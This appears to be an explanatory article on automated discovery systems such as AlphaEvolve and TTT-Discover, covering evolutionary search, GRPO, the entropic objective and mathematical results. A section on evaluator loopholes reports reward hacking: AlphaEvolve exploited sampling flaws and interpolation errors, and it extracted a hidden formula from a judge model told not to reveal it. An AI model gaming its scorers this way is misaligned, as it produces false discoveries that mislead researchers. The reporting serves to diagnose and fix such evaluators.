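# Automated scientific discovery systems: from evolutionary code search to reinforcement learning over the research process

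## What these systems are and how they learn from a score

An automated scientific discovery system is software that proposes candidate solutions or hypotheses, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. In most such systems built since 2023, the proposals come from a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which writes text and code. A candidate might be a program that constructs a mathematical object, a faster routine for a graphics processor, a change to the way another neural network trains, or a guess about what a gene does. An evaluator, which may be a program, an experiment or a judge, scores each candidate. The reward is the number the designers want the system to raise, usually the evaluator's score. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to scored result.

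All of these systems run roughly the same loop. The model proposes a candidate, and the same model or a second one implements it in runnable form. A computer or a laboratory runs it, and the evaluator scores the outcome. The system then keeps the candidate for reuse, adjusts the model based on the score, or discards the candidate. The steps differ slightly between papers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on long research tasks, describes a four-step round in which an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line) proposes a direction, implements the change, observes the result and decides how to proceed. In *EurekAgent* (2026), a first agent session checks the problem setup before the search starts, and it can stop and ask a person if the setup looks broken. Other sessions then propose hypotheses and implement them in parallel, while the surrounding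 software records and ranks the scored solutions. The early check matters because every later round builds on the scores of earlier ones.

### Which parts of research they automate

A full study involves choosing a question, having an idea, writing code, running the experiment, analysing the results, writing them up and getting the work reviewed. Most discovery systems automate some of the middle steps. A person picks the problem and writes the evaluator, the system searches for candidates that score well, and a person works out what the highest-scoring candidate means.

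*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, divides research into eight stages, from idea generation to posters and talks. It finds that most documented systems concentrate on the early stages, especially literature review, coding and experiments. Systems that attempt the whole sequence are better at producing ideas, code, experiments and drafts than at validation. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the early stages producing things, while the later ones require judgment and accountability. They worry most about the handoffs between stages. An idea can look novel but fail when implemented, or code can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. A system that automates several stages in a row can carry such a mistake into the finished paper.

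### Where the score comes from

Evaluators fall into four broad kinds, which differ in how many resources they need to produce a score, how long they take, and how much the score varies across repeated tests.

An exact check usually needs the fewest resources. If the task is to find a large set of points with no three in a line, a short program can confirm that a proposed set obeys the rule and count its members. The answer typically comes back within seconds or minutes and is the same every time. However, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that this approach reaches only the parts of science that have such evaluators. Errors in the checking code can also make the score wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the AlphaEvolve system, describes candidate programs that received a high score because they returned a data type the scoring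 function didn't expect. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Measured performance, such as a program's running time or a trained network's accuracy, takes more resources to obtain and is somewhat noisy. The same code runs at slightly different speeds on different machines and days. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) timed their sorting routines on 100 machines and used the fifth percentile of the measurements to get a dependable figure. Scoring a neural network design can take hours because it requires training the network first.

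Some candidates, such as a research idea or a finished paper, have no natural measurement, so the score is a judge's opinion. Human experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Kong and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only about 0.41. The automated reviewer in that study reached 0.42, so a language model can apparently match the agreement between two people at far lower cost. That level of agreement is low, however. Language-model judges also tend to favour long answers, positive verdicts and their own writing, and hidden instructions in a text can manipulate them.

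Physical experiments are usually the slowest and most expensive evaluators. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics that could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, though a typical one then ran for four days. Biological measurements are also noisy, so Adam grew several copies of each yeast strain and compared them statistically. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and resolves only part of the question, with mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing and a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates.

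### Two ways of using the score

Once a score exists, a system can use it to change what the model reads or to change the model.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of scored candidates. In each round, the software prompts a language model with some of the better ones to produce an improved version. It scores the new candidate and adds it to the pool if it is good enough. Most designs also keep some weaker but unusual candidates, because a pool full of near-copies of the current leader soon stops improving. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve in these terms, with the language model supplying the mutations and a user-written evaluator measuring fitness.

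The model is frozen during such a search, meaning that its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) stay fixed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare a frozen model to a student who never internalises the new ideas behind an assignment. All the experience is stored in the pool, so deleting the pool erases it. One advantage of this approach is that the user needs no access to the weights, so it works with commercial models offered only as an online service. Another is that a person can open the pool and read what the search has found.

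Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that outputs like those that earned high reward become more likely. Because these changes stay in the model, training on one problem may help with the next. The user needs access to the weights and the hardware to train them, and a flaw in the reward affects what the model tends to produce as well as the contents of a pool. A system can also combine the two approaches by keeping a pool of past solutions for its prompts while training the model on the scores.

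### GRPO, with an example

To adjust a model, a training method has to know whether a given reward is good or bad for that particular task. A score of 0.6 might be a triumph on a hard problem and a failure on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

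advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To limit how much the model changes, training caps how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. In the original experiment, with 64 answers per question, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

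Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. One fails and scores 0, two match the best known solution and score 1.0, and one beats it with 1.1. The mean is 0.775. The standard deviation is about 0.449, using the formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which divides by the number of attempts.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 0 | −0.775 | −1.72 |
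| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| New best | 1.1 | 0.325 | 0.72 |

The only attempt that discovered anything gets an advantage of 0.72, and the two that matched existing knowledge get 0.50 each. Those two together, at 1.00, influence the model's update more than the discovery does. The scores in the group differ mostly between attempts that failed and attempts that didn't, so the model mostly learns to avoid failing.

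These values depend on the other attempts in the group. If a third ordinary result replaces the failure, the new best gets 1.73 and the ordinary attempts drop to −0.58. GRPO therefore singles out an exceptional result clearly only once failures have become rare. By then the model may have settled into a narrow range of safe answers, a loss of variety known as mode collapse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the difficulty to standard reinforcement learning's goal of a high average reward, since a discovery requires only one excellent result, regardless of the average.

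Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the evaluator. If four equally good answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the model trains strongly on differences that are only noise. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents with a language model as judge, omits the division for this reason, since repeated judgments of the same answer can differ slightly. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

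### Pipelines built for training

Many research pipelines save little beyond their best results, which is enough for evolutionary search but not for training. A reinforcement-learning-aware pipeline is designed so that its scored outcomes can train the model that runs it. This requires a full record of each attempt, including the model's input at every step, its actions, their results, and the reward that followed. GRPO also requires several attempts from the same starting point and an evaluator that can score them all without human help.

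*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a record for an imaginary agent investigating whether GRPO groups larger than 16 improve mathematical reasoning. The agent makes a plan and searches for papers, and both steps earn a reward of zero, even though they may have determined whether the study succeeded. Working out which steps deserve credit for a final score is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the research gets longer.

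*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for mathematics and theoretical computer science. The system stores its candidate strategies, critiques, drafts and revisions, including the rejected ones, and the paper suggests using them later to train the underlying model. It identifies credit assignment as the main obstacle to this training and proposes comparing candidates that branched off from the same context and ended differently, which is similar to how GRPO compares outputs within a group.

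### Earlier systems, 2005 to 2023

The loop is older than language models. Adam went into service at the end of 2005 and reasoned with a logical model of yeast metabolism. It looked for known yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had found, searched other organisms for genes that encode the same enzymes, and picked the most similar yeast genes as candidates. Its robots then grew yeast strains lacking each candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and the software compared the growth curves. Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. People checked three of those conclusions with manual experiments and found support for six more in the literature.

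Adam also concluded, wrongly or at least without enough evidence, that a certain gene encoded the enzyme glutaminase. The growth experiments were consistent with this, but the gene was already known to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could equally explain the growth data. The experiments had worked properly, but Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so its hypotheses did not include the alternative.

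Neural architecture search introduced reinforcement learning to these systems. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small "controller" network to write descriptions of larger image-recognition networks. They trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on a set of validation images, and used the cube of that accuracy as the reward for updating the controller. The controller went through 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once on 800 graphics processors. The search took two weeks, according to a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The winning design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of similar design. Zoph and Le computed that figure once, on a held-out split, meaning test data the search had no access to.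 Held-out data matters because a search through thousands of designs would probably find some that fit the validation images by luck.

DeepMind then applied reinforcement learning to the discovery of algorithms, using specialised agents derived from AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, which treats the search for a matrix multiplication algorithm as a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication task, and each move subtracts a simple component from it. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Every move corresponds to one multiplication in the resulting algorithm, and reaching all zeros guarantees that the algorithm is correct.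 For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, beating the record of 49 set by Volker Strassen's work of 1969.

AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with processor instructions, adding one at a time to build a sorting routine. Its reward combined correctness on test inputs with speed. Mankowitz and colleagues report a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. The savings are small, but programs call these routines constantly, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the new versions.

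Each of these agents had its own purpose-built game and a network trained from scratch to play it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, which instead put an existing language model inside an evolutionary loop without changing its weights. The user supplies a scoring function and a program skeleton with one part missing. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of that part, ordered by score, and the model writes the next one. The pool of programs is divided into "islands" that evolve independently. Every four hours the software wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a top program on a surviving one, so that a dead end on one island does not trap the whole search. A run used about a million samples from the model.

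The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with three values per dimension in which no three points lie in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. FunSearch also produced a program that raised the known lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

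Romera-Paredes and colleagues judged that FunSearch suited problems with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. They considered theorem proving outside its scope because they saw no clear way to give partial credit for a proof attempt.

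## AlphaEvolve: evolving programs with a fixed language model

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch and runs the same kind of evolutionary search on a larger scale. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved functions of at most 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, and an evaluation can run for hours on many machines.

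### One cycle of the search

The user first writes the evaluator, a Python function called `evaluate` that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The user also supplies a starting program and puts a comment before and after each block that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects these blocks to the evaluator. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a few functions that return constants.

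At the start of each cycle, the software draws a parent program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The user can add equations, advice or whole papers, and the software can choose at random between alternative wordings to get more varied replies. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt. These instructions then evolve in a separate database, a process Novikov and colleagues call meta prompt evolution.

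The model replies with edits, each written as a pair of code blocks, one with the exact lines to find and one with their replacement. For very short programs, the user can have it rewrite the whole block of code instead. In the white paper's example, the task is to improve an image classifier, and the prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model suggests a larger network and a training method that discourages large weights. The original system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

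The new program then goes through staged tests, which Novikov and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. A small-scale run first removes programs that crash. The rest face harder test cases, advancing only if they did well enough in earlier stages. The search needs relatively few candidates, so it can use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to test a single one. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

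Finally, promising programs enter the database with their scores. Novikov and colleagues say only that the database was inspired by a combination of two older methods, both of which preserve variety. The first, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by traits other than quality and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. A short program with a mediocre score can then survive as the best of the short ones and may later lead to a better program. The second method divides the pool into islands that evolve separately, as FunSearch did.

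Scoring programs on several metrics often improved the result on a single metric, even when the researchers cared only about that one. The researchers suspect this is because programs that do well on different metrics have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

### Why it often evolves a search program

A language model can search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of circles, by writing programs that output the object directly. This is slow because each candidate requires a call to the model, which takes far longer than checking a packing. During one call, an ordinary local search, which makes small changes to an object and keeps those that help, can test a huge number of candidates.

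*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes a "search mode" in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of tested candidates.

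Each program starts from the best object found so far, so the search favors programs that can improve it. Early in a run, successful programs tend to make large changes to a crude object, while later ones refine a good one. Several quite different programs, run in sequence, often produce the final object. People learn little from reading this sequence of programs, though they can still study the object.

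To find general patterns, Georgiev and colleagues used a "generalizer mode", in which one program has to produce good objects of every size. AlphaEvolve has access to its best solutions for small sizes, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over a range of sizes. This is harder, but a successful program can suggest a theorem. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build the object directly work better for highly symmetric solutions, which short code can describe, and that search programs work better for irregular ones.

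### Ablations

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much worse the results get. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. For both tasks, they tested giving the model the same starting program every time, so that nothing evolved, and removing problem-specific context from the prompt. For matrix multiplication, they also tested turning off meta prompt evolution, using only a small model, and letting only one component of the program evolve.

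Every removal made the results clearly worse. However, the tests covered only two tasks, with three runs per setting, and they do not show whether evolution beats stronger forms of repeated sampling.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. Their test problem, an autocorrelation inequality, concerns how low the peak can be when one convolves a non-negative function with itself (roughly, measures its overlap with a shifted mirror image). The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still much better value, beating the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, possibly because weaker models add variety.

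### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The usual method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. Researchers try to reduce this number, even if that requires more additions, because a method for 4×4 matrices can also multiply large matrices divided into 4×4 grids of blocks. Each multiplication of entries then becomes a multiplication of large blocks, which takes much more computation than adding them.

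All recipes of this kind correspond to ways of splitting up a 16×16×16 array of numbers, the matrix multiplication tensor T. For the product C = AB, T(i, j, k) is 1 if the ith entry of A times the jth entry of B is part of the kth entry of C, and 0 otherwise. A recipe with R multiplications writes T as a sum of R simple terms:

T(i, j, k) = u₁(i) v₁(j) w₁(k) + … + u_R(i) v_R(j) w_R(k)

Each term stands for one multiplication. The algorithm takes a weighted sum of the entries of A using the weights u, takes another of the entries of B using the weights v, and multiplies the two sums. The weights w determine how much of the product is added to each entry of C. The rank of the tensor is the smallest R for which such a decomposition exists.

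Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Mathematicians also knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications that don't come from decomposing the matrix multiplication tensor, but those can't be used recursively on larger matrices.

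AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights. The starting program was a standard numerical optimizer, which fills u, v and w with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the sum comes close to T. The evaluator scored each new version by running it on several matrix sizes from multiple random starting points. It recorded the lowest R reached for each size and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction matters because R is a whole number that rarely falls. If a change raises the success rate at R = 49 from, say, 10% to 30%, the score goes up even though the lowest R stays the same.

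Numerical optimizers produce values like 0.4998, which reproduce T only approximately. The evaluator therefore rounded every value to the nearest integer or half-integer. If the rounded terms add up to exactly T, the algorithm is correct, with no numerical error.

Evolving the winning optimizer took 15 mutations. Among other changes, the model added random noise to encourage exploration and a gradually increasing penalty on values far from integers and half-integers to reduce rounding error. The prompt had asked for near-integer solutions, and the starting program already allowed complex numbers.

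AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody had found a recursive method that used fewer than 49 outside modular arithmetic. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, the new algorithm needs a number of multiplications that grows as n^2.792 rather than n^2.807. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. For example, it cut the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 one from 93 to 90. It only matched the existing records of 23 for 3×3 matrices and 93 for 5×5.

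The reliance on complex numbers was a drawback for real matrices, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. In June 2025, a month after the white paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version without complex numbers. It also gave a rational-coefficient equivalent of AlphaEvolve's complex algorithm for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then improved the numerical accuracy of the 4×4 algorithm, still using 48 multiplications.

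### Results on open mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for an object with the best possible value of some quantity. Starting from simple or random objects, it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. These percentages are for a selected set of problems, and Tao and Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the ones that led to discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Many of the matched results are probably optimal. The improvements vary a lot in size. The side of the smallest known hexagon that holds 12 unit hexagons fell from 4.000 to 3.942, while the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly two sets of numbers can interleave, fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

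*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* extends this work to 67 problems. It shows the system's limits more clearly because it includes failures, as well as problems that its four authors tried only briefly. It isn't an independent test, since one of them, Wagner, also co-wrote the white paper. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
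| --- | --- | --- |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64×64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Bound on the size of difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Exponent comparing sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 |

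The grid result is probably the most striking of these. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but failed to find them in many months, and AlphaEvolve found them in a few days. On the sums and differences problem, mathematicians later raised the bound to 1.1731 with methods close to the original ones.

On a second autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimization. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and its programs also began to use gradients, eventually reaching 0.961. The quick experiment had clearly stopped well short of what the system could do, so the result of a single short run is weak evidence of how hard a problem is.

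In one case, three AI systems took a result from discovery to verified proof. A Kakeya set in a finite space is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it small. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions that slightly refined the best known bound. Deep Think, a Gemini system for long reasoning, derived a formula for the construction's size and produced a proof. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

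AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by Georgiev and colleagues. They believed they knew the exact set of constants for which an inequality about the roots of polynomials holds, and they expected the search to confirm this, but the results suggested a larger set. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to add up to zero. From this they conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, has since proved.

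AlphaEvolve also failed on many problems. It found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices, or several conjectures about polynomials, though this is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums along evenly spaced terms never exceed 2 in absolute value. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms without help and 380 after a hint.

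AlphaEvolve did much better when the score rewarded partial progress. In the search for seven equal cylinders that all touch each other, one could score an arrangement by counting the touching pairs, but this number stays the same while the cylinders move closer together. The researchers used the distances between the cylinders instead, and AlphaEvolve found a near-perfect numerical solution in two hours. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at problems within reach of existing mathematics where nobody has had time to find the right combination of standard ideas, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

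### How much the experts contributed

Many of these results depended on advice from the researchers. The 112-point grid came after they told AlphaEvolve that the best solution was probably close to symmetric, with most points near the edges. For difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record until they gave it code for a known construction.

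Sometimes a small hint was enough for AlphaEvolve to find a better construction. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. In a two-dimensional space of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only around q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and later matched the known result.

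They report that subject experts always got much better results than other users, and that their own prompting improved with practice. Similarly, the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. This seems to conflict with a setup time of a few hours, but the hours probably cover setting up one more problem for people who already know the system, while the months include learning how to use it.

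### When the evaluator had loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues describe three cases in which AlphaEvolve raised its score through a flaw in their setup. The first occurred on the first problem they tried, before they had thought of search mode. AlphaEvolve proposed a function, and the evaluator estimated integrals of it by sampling it at a limited number of points. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited the sampling and got impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which worked on their other autocorrelation problems.

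Another flaw was in the scoring for the problem of finding the smallest possible density of triangles in a graph for every density of edges. Each candidate was a list of 100 graphs, which the evaluator plotted as points, with edge density on one axis and triangle density on the other. It joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The true boundary consists of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two achievable points can pass below it, where no graph exists. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and achieved an area smaller than the true minimum.

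The researchers noticed the error because a theorem by Razborov had already established the answer. On an open problem, they would have had no known answer to compare against, and the result might have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for all graphs, and the search then converged to the correct curve.

In the last case, the evaluator included a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that guess a hidden function by questioning a model that had been given the function. The researchers instructed the model to answer simple questions but never reveal the whole function. They used a very cheap model because testing one program took hundreds of questions. Some questions led it to write out the formula, for example while explaining whether the function was periodic. The best programs then just got faster at extracting the formula. Restricting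 the model to "yes" or "no" stopped it from revealing the formula, but its answers were still often wrong.

An evaluator can also work correctly but test only part of what the researchers want. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangles needed to cover a square grid except for one cell in each row and column. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for those sizes but performed inconsistently on others.

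### Gains in Google's own systems

The white paper also covers four engineering problems at Google. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave capacity unused when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still partly free. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula that ranks the available machines for each job, using a simulator of past workloads to score candidates. Google tested the resulting formula, which is a few lines long, on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It then deployed the formula everywhere, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already judged suitable, so it can't send a job to a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug the formula.

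AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, a low-level routine for an accelerator chip. The kernel cuts large matrix multiplications into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile size, based on actual running times. It used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The optimization took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months.

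AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for the attention step in a large language model by 32%, editing code that a compiler had already optimized. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Its contribution to chip design was more modest. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip, but tools used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

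### Applications and general release in 2026

Google DeepMind's company report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many more applications. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a standard problem in running power grids, it raised how often a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It suggested circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor that had a tenth of the error of earlier circuits. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and has become a regular tool in TPU design.

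Google Cloud released AlphaEvolve to all customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then sends candidate programs to the customer, who runs them on any machine and returns the scores. The announcement includes statements from about twenty organisations. The payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. FM Logistic shortened warehouse routes by 10.4%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer and calls the work an encouraging first step, but does not report a speedup.

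Google selected these testimonials, and they don't show how often customers tried the system and gained nothing. Some are also questionable. For example, a group at Old Dominion University states that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s with no prior knowledge of that literature, but Gemini's training data may well have included that literature.

The mathematical results are much easier for outsiders to check than the savings in data centres and training, because anyone can test a published construction, while the only evidence for the savings is Google's own account. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on the use of AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, argues that AI-based discoveries in mathematics need either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies them. Several outsiders have built on AlphaEvolve's results, including the work on 4×4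 matrices and Tang's proof. Damek Davis tried a range of other optimization methods on the first autocorrelation problem and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's bound.

Outside groups have also tested the approach by building their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Much of the performance therefore seems not to depend on Google's particular software, although the two systems didn't have equal computing budgets in this comparison.

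All of these applications have an evaluator that runs without people. Novikov and colleagues name the need for such an evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because it puts tasks that need manual experiments out of scope. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some of their experiments. AlphaEvolve can use a language model's judgment as a score, but its developers have not optimized it for that.

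## TTT-Discover: training the model on the problem it is solving

TTT-Discover, short for "test-time training to discover", builds on a pool of earlier solutions as AlphaEvolve does, but it also trains the model on its own attempts while the search runs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues released it in January 2026. They reported results for every problem they tried in mathematics, GPU programming, programming contests and biology, including those where it set no record.

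### Test-time training

Developers usually train a model on many examples and then fix its weights, so the same weights have to work for every new case. In test-time training, the system trains on each new case as it arrives, updating the weights before giving an answer. As *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) explains, each test case defines its own learning problem, and the updated model has to do well only on that case.

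Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace test-time training to locally weighted regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that fits a new model to the data points nearest each query. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Yu Sun, who also worked on TTT-Discover, and others. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted an image classifier to cope with corrupted pictures. The correct labels were unavailable at test time, so the system trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, which made its classifications more accurate. AlphaProof later used test-time training on olympiad mathematics. For each hard problem, it generated easier related ones and trained on them with reinforcement learning.

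A model can train on the discovery problem it is solving because the evaluator can score any attempt. This would be cheating if the system could see the answer, but nobody has the answer.

### Why a good average is the wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes average reward because people will use the trained model repeatedly. After a discovery, nobody needs the trained weights, so the model can fail on almost every attempt as long as one attempt beats the best known solution.

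Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a GPU program whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but would earn almost the same reward as matching the record. Training a model to maximize its average reward may therefore favour safe answers. Ordinary training also starts every attempt from the same point, which limits how far the model can get in one response. TTT-Discover changes the training objective to favour exceptional results and starts most attempts from earlier solutions, so progress can accumulate.

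### The entropic objective

Instead of the mean reward, TTT-Discover maximizes the entropic objective:

J = log( mean of exp(β × reward) )

The mean is over the attempts the model makes from one starting solution. The positive number β (beta) sets how much the high rewards count. When β is close to zero, maximizing J is nearly the same as maximizing the average reward. When β is very large, only the best attempt matters, because the exponential function grows so fast. In training, each rollout gets a weight:

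weight = exp(β × reward) / mean of exp(β × reward)

The weights average 1, so subtracting 1 from each turns them into advantages, which training uses as it does in GRPO. The four attempts from the earlier GRPO example had rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. With β = 20, their exponentials are 1, about 485 million (twice) and about 3.58 billion, and the mean is about 1.14 billion.

| Attempt | Reward | Weight | Entropic advantage | GRPO advantage |
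| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.72 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.50 |
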